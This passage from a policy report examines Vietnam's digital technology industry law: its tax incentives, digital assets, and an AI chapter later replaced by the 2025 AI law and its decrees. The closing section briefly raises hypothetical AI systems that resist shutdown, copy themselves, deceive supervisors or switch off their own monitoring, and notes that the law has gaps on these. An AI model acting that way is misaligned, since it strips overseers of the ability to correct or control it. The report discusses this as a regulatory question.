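The condition on chips is the weak one because it does little to move the industry beyond assembly, which officials had said the law would help do. A foreign company could assemble phones from foreign designs and still qualify by using chips tested in Vietnam.

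### The changes of late 2025

Because the incentives mostly depend on other laws, the Assembly can change them without amending this one. It soon did so for high technology. According to EY's *Update on certain provisions regarding tax incentives for high-tech activities* (2026), a new Law on High Technology, in force from 1 July 2026, gives some high-tech companies the 10 percent rate for 25 years, ten years longer than the middle tier. A company qualifies by doing research in high technology, or by meeting a minimum share of local content and spending at least 1 percent of its net revenue, after deducting inputs, on research in Vietnam.

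"Strategic technology enterprises" get the same terms, but domestic investors must normally own at least 51 percent of them. This rule does more to advance the goal of having domestic companies master core technology than any tax provision in the digital technology law.

In December 2025 the Assembly also passed a new investment law, *Viet Nam's Law on Investment 2025* (2025), which took effect on 1 March 2026. Article 28's references to investment law now mean this law, so companies keep the special tiers only to the extent that it provides for them.

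The exemption for specialists is in a similar position. Article 49 added it to the 2007 personal income tax law, and Vietnam's Ministry of Justice lists a new law on that tax, in force from 1 July 2026. The high-tech law has its own five-year exemption for research staff, but it would not cover everyone Article 49 covers, such as people who only teach.

### Controlled testing

The final law has one sentence on controlled testing, which the reviewing committee and the deputies had argued about at length. That sentence, in Article 8, allows organisations and enterprises to test digital technology products and services in line with this law and the law on science, technology and innovation. It does not mention business models, and it drops the condition, criticised by Tran Van Khai, that a product must come from "digital convergence".

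Article 8 does not name the body that approves a trial. Article 34 refers to products "licensed for controlled testing", so companies need permission. Under the draft development programme for 2026 to 2030, every province is to license and run at least one trial, so provinces will probably approve many of the trials.

The protection from liability is equally limited. Article 4 calls for a mechanism to exempt agencies, companies and individuals that take part, and Article 12 prohibits obtaining the exemption by fraud. The final text omits the redraft's detailed rules on civil, administrative and criminal liability. Nguyen Chi Dung had said in May that the government might move the general mechanism to the science law. It seems to have done so, and companies have to check that law to find out what they would be liable for.

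### Digital assets

Article 46 defines a digital asset as an asset under the Civil Code, in the form of digital data, that people create, issue, store, transfer and authenticate with digital technology. Because this definition makes digital assets property, owners can rely on ordinary property law in a dispute over ownership or inheritance.

Article 47 divides digital assets into three classes:

- **Virtual assets** can serve for exchange or investment.
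- **Crypto assets** use cryptography or similar technology to authenticate the asset when someone creates, issues, stores or transfers it.
- **Other digital assets** are a residual class for the government to define.

The classes overlap because the law defines virtual assets by their purpose and crypto assets by their technology. Bitcoin fits both. This could matter because Article 48 calls for business conditions only for crypto asset services.

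The final text closes the redraft's gap on securities. Article 47 excludes them from both virtual assets and crypto assets, so a company share issued on a blockchain remains a security.

VietNamNet's June report said the law provides mechanisms for ownership, transactions and security. Article 48 only lists these as subjects for the government to regulate, along with money laundering and terrorist financing. The law classifies digital assets as property but leaves nearly all the rules for trading them to decrees.

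### Decrees, targets and results

The government issued the main implementing decree, *Decree 353/2025/ND-CP measures to implement Law on Digital Technology Industry* (2025), on 31 December 2025, the day before most of the law took effect. Nguyen Chi Dung signed it. The ministry's circulars on incentives, imports and purchasing had taken effect in late October and early November.

Article 9 also requires a development programme. The draft by Thủ tướng Chính phủ covers 2026 to 2030, but the known copy has no number or date, so the prime minister may not have signed it. It sets these targets for 2030:

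- at least $300 billion in revenue, about double the $152 billion of 2024
- 100,000 digital technology companies, at least five of them on a par with those of advanced countries
- more than 3 million workers
- 16 to 20 digital technology zones
- at least $55 billion a year in exports by Vietnamese digital companies

The revenue target is ambitious because it requires growth of about 12 percent a year from 2024, compared with just over 6 percent a year between 2019 and 2024. The target for workers is twice the 1.5 million that Nguyen Huy Dung reported for 2023.

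The draft's goal of 100,000 companies would be a step towards the goal of 150,000 by 2035 that VietNamNet reported from Lich's press conference. That report gives no starting figure, and no official count of companies or jobs for 2026 has been found, so nobody can yet tell whether the industry is on track to meet these goals.

Even good figures for 2026 would be weak evidence of the law's effect. Most of the law took effect only in January 2026, and chip plants usually take years to build. The industry was already growing under the 2006 law, and the government changed the tax, investment and high-tech laws at almost the same time, so their effects would be very hard to separate. Investment in AI has also boomed worldwide.

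The gaps in the tax law may eventually help show whether the incentives work. Key digital services get a special rate, but ordinary ones outside the zones do not. If the key services grew faster after 2025 than before, and the ordinary ones did not, that would be some evidence that the incentives work. The evidence would be weak, because the ministry is likely to call a service "key" when it already expects it to grow.

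## The law's rules on artificial intelligence and what replaced them

The Law on Digital Technology Industry had a short chapter on AI, developed from articles that the Ministry of Information and Communications drafted during Nguyen Huy Dung's tenure. The chapter was in force for 59 days, from 1 January to 28 February 2026. The Law on Artificial Intelligence (No. 134/2025/QH15, "the AI law") then replaced it with longer and more demanding rules.

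### The AI chapter of June 2025

Article 3 defined an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy, can adapt after it goes into use, and infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The definition covered chatbots and credit-scoring programs. The same clause classed AI systems as digital technology products, so the law's incentives for those products could apply to them.

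Chapter IV had five articles. Article 41 set out the principles that AI should serve people, treat them fairly, be transparent and explainable, stay under human control, and comply with the laws on cybersecurity, data and consumer protection. Article 42 called for a national AI strategy.

Article 43 created two categories of system with extra duties:

- **High-risk systems** could seriously harm health, rights, public interests or social order. There were three exceptions: systems for specific tasks with limited impact, systems that help people improve their work, and systems that check finished human work without replacing human decisions.
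- **High-impact systems** served many purposes and had large numbers of users and parameters and a large volume of data. The article gave no figure for any of these.

Both kinds had to meet requirements on technology, transparency, data governance, supervision and cybersecurity. Article 43 listed only these headings and left the government to set the detailed requirements.

Under Article 44, a system that interacted directly with people had to tell them it was an AI, unless this was obvious. Only AI-made products listed by the science minister needed a mark that users or machines could recognise.

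Article 45 divided the duties among three groups. Developers, who research and build AI systems, had to follow only the principles. Providers, who sell systems under their own brand, also had to give the notices, apply the marks and meet the requirements for high-risk and high-impact systems. Deployers, who manage systems in use, had to meet those requirements and follow nearly all the principles. AmCham had asked in 2024 for lighter duties on developers, and the final text included them. It dropped the exemption for open-source developers, but this made little difference to them.

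### A hospital's diagnostic system

Suppose a hospital buys software that reads chest scans and flags possible tumours for a doctor. The hospital is the deployer and the seller is the provider. The chapter required the hospital to protect patients' data, manage risks for as long as it used the software, and keep the software under human control. Nobody had to notify the patient, who does not interact with the software, or the doctor, who knows what it is. A chatbot that asked patients about their symptoms would have needed a notice.

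The hospital could not have told from the law's text whether the software was high-risk. A missed tumour can kill, so the software meets the general definition. But it helps a doctor do better work, so the second exception applies. If it only checked scans that the doctor had already read, the third would apply as well. Even if it cleared healthy scans with no doctor involved, the seller could still argue that reading scans is a specific task with limited impact.

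A decree might not have settled this, because under Article 43 the government had to detail the requirements but not the definitions. Even a hospital that accepted the high-risk label would have had to wait for a decree to learn what tests, records and supervision it needed.

### The argument over a short chapter

During drafting, dientuungdung.vn's article *Dự thảo Luật Công nghiệp công nghệ số* presented the chapter as a way to encourage AI and limit its risks. Nguyen Chi Dung had defended the chapter's flexible principles in the May debate.

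The final chapter did little to address the objection that companies could not know their duties until the decrees were issued. Technical standards will change, so there is good reason to leave them to decrees, but the need for flexibility is a weaker justification for leaving companies unsure whether the rules apply to them.

Nguyen Chi Dung's claim that no country had a comprehensive model to copy was also doubtful. The European Union, though not a country, had adopted its AI Act in 2024. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* (2026), Vietnam's AI law took many of its concepts from that act.

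### A separate law within six months

It is unclear exactly when the government decided to write a separate AI law. A second draft, VIBonline's *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), is dated 6 October 2025, less than four months after the Assembly passed the Law on Digital Technology Industry. Nguyen Manh Hung, who had also argued for that law, presented the AI bill on 21 November. VJST's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described the bill as a flexible framework that could keep up with the technology. Nguyen Chi Dung had made much the same case for the chapter the bill would replace.

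The Assembly passed the AI law on 10 December, 19 days after Hung presented it. The Law on Digital Technology Industry had taken almost seven months from presentation to vote. When that law's AI chapter took effect on 1 January, the Assembly had already voted to repeal it, so companies had little reason to prepare for it.

Article 33 of the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) repealed these parts of the earlier law from 1 March 2026:

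- all of Chapter IV (Articles 41 to 45)
- the definition of an AI system in Article 3
- the promise in Article 4 of the highest incentives for AI
- the ban in Article 12 on using AI against national interests, public safety, people's rights or good customs
- the entry in Article 34 for high-risk systems, high-impact systems and marked AI products in the industry database

The repeal left the practical support for AI companies in place. In the text passed by the National Assembly of Vietnam, Article 1 still lists AI within the law's scope, Article 18 has provinces help pay for staff on AI projects, and the incentives in Article 28 are unchanged. These articles now use a term that the law no longer defines, so readers presumably have to take the definition from the AI law. That definition is similar but does not class AI systems as digital technology products. This probably matters little,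 because Article 20 of the AI law entitles AI companies to the highest incentives available under the earlier law and several others.

### How the two laws differ

| | AI chapter of June 2025 | AI law |
|---|---|---|
| Risk classes | High-risk and high-impact | High, medium and low risk |
| Who classifies a system | Not stated | The provider, before launch |
| Before launch | Requirements left to a decree | Notice to the ministry for medium and high risk; conformity assessment for high risk |
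| AI-made content | Marks on products listed by the minister | Machine-readable marks on audio, images and video; visible labels on imitations of real people or events |
| Serious incidents | No specific rule | Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system; all parties must report |
| Penalties | None in the chapter | Administrative or criminal, with fines left to a decree |
| Systems already in use | No transition period | 12 months to comply, or 18 in health, education and finance |

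The medium-risk class covers systems that could confuse or manipulate people who do not realise they are dealing with an AI or AI-made content.

The AI law also puts many more duties in the statute itself. Providers of high-risk systems must manage the quality of their training data, keep technical documents and logs, and design the system so that people can supervise it and step in. They don't have to disclose source code or trade secrets. A foreign provider of a high-risk system needs a legal contact point in Vietnam, and a commercial presence or authorised representative there if the system requires certification. Still, six of the seven articles in the chapter on risk leave further details to the government.

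The compensation rule could be the most expensive change. If a high-risk system causes damage, the deployer must compensate the victim, even if the deployer managed and used the system correctly. The deployer can recover the money from the provider or developer only if they have agreed to reimburse it, so hospitals and banks have a strong reason to negotiate such a clause before they buy. The deployer is exempt if the victim caused all the damage on purpose, or in cases of force majeure or emergency.

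### The decrees of 2026

The AI law also took effect without its detailed rules. The government opened a consultation on them on 9 February 2026 and adopted them as Decree 142 on 30 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Classification criteria for high and medium risk AI* (2026). The decree took effect the next day, two months after the law.

Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) explains that providers give notification by declaring each system's risk class on a national portal. The portal automatically issues an identification code, so the ministry does not approve each system first. Providers and deployers must report urgent incidents within 72 hours and other serious ones within five working days, with a follow-up report within 15 days. MLex's *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines*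 (2026) noted that these deadlines are looser than those in the draft decree.

The decree specifies what risk management involves for high-risk systems. According to Nam Dương's *How is the high-risk artificial intelligence system managed from May 2026?*, providers must, among other things, assess risks to rights and safety, check that the data are representative, and review the safeguards after any major change. Deployers must watch for faults, ensure that people can intervene, and warn the provider and the authorities of serious dangers.

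Companies still could not do everything the decree required. VCI Legal's *Vietnam's New AI Decree 142* (2026) noted in May that the duty to mark and label AI content applied immediately, but the portal was not running and it was unclear who was licensed to assess high-risk systems. In June, Tilleke & Gibbins found that the portal had still not opened and the government had announced no formal alternative. VCI Legal's outline of the decree lists eight chapters, none of them on fines.

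The decree also tied the high-risk class to a list from the prime minister. Deputy Prime Minister Ho Quoc Dung signed that list as Decision 33, which Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Danh mục hệ thống trí tuệ nhân tạo có rủi ro cao* (2026) reported on 2 July. The decision took effect on 15 August. BMVN had asked for such a list two years earlier.

Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026) counts 46 systems on the list:

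| Sector | Systems | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | 31 | Autonomous driving, air traffic management |
| Ethnic and religious affairs | 7 | Deciding applications without official review |
| Education | 3 | Automatic exams and ranking of learners |
| Healthcare | 2 | Surgical robots that act without staff confirming each relevant change |
| Banking | 2 | Granting credit without a credit officer's approval |
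| Judicial proceedings | 1 | Large-scale biometric systems in public civil cases |

The hospital's software reads scans and does not treat anyone, so it matches neither healthcare entry and is probably not high-risk. If only staff use it, it may well be low-risk, since the decree can exempt internal systems from the higher classes. The hospital would then avoid the strict rule on compensation, but would still have to report a serious incident. The Ministry of Health could also add its own safety rules under Article 6 of the AI law.

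The list is much easier to apply than the old chapter and gives companies certainty, but it omits diagnostic systems. The AI law defines high-risk systems as those capable of significant damage to life or health, and software that misses tumours can clearly do that. The prime minister can add diagnostic systems later, but until then patients have weaker protection than the general definition suggests.

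Enforcement has barely begun. Listed systems that were already running on 15 August have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until 1 September 2027 in health, education and finance. Systems launched in the six months after 15 August must comply by 1 March 2027 in every sector, so a new surgical robot could face an earlier deadline than one already in use.

### The risks covered, and loss of human control

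Both laws address safety, people's rights, deception and security, but the AI law is more specific, especially on deception. It bans the deliberate, systematic use of faked people or events to manipulate others when this causes serious harm, as well as fake content that could seriously endanger national security. It also forbids exploiting the weaknesses of children, the elderly and other vulnerable groups. The AI rules in both laws exempt systems used solely for defence, security or state cryptography.

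Neither law directly addresses loss of control, meaning a highly capable AI that people can no longer correct or shut down. The earlier law had two short principles on human control: AI systems must not "exceed human control", and people must be able to control algorithms and models. Deployers did not have to follow the second principle, and the chapter included no test for either.

The AI law goes further. Article 4 requires people to keep the ability to intervene in all of a system's decisions and behaviour, which VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the government's translation, calls "human oversight". Article 7 prohibits disabling or falsifying the means of human supervision, and the authorities can order a system suspended or recalled after a serious incident. These rules would help with some failures of control, but they mostly concern who is responsible for a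 decision. Decision 33 likewise states that using AI does not transfer an official's authority or responsibility.

The AI law has no rules on systems that resist shutdown, copy themselves or deceive the people supervising them. If a system switched off its own monitoring, the event would count as a serious incident only if it caused significant damage or was likely to.

In one respect, the AI law covers advanced AI less well than the chapter it replaced. The chapter's vague high-impact category specifically covered the largest general-purpose systems, and the AI law has no equivalent. According to index.vn's *Classification of AI system risk levels into high, medium and low*, Decree 142 classifies a model only when it is part of a specific system. A company could therefore train a very powerful model in Vietnam without having to classify it until someone built it into a system.
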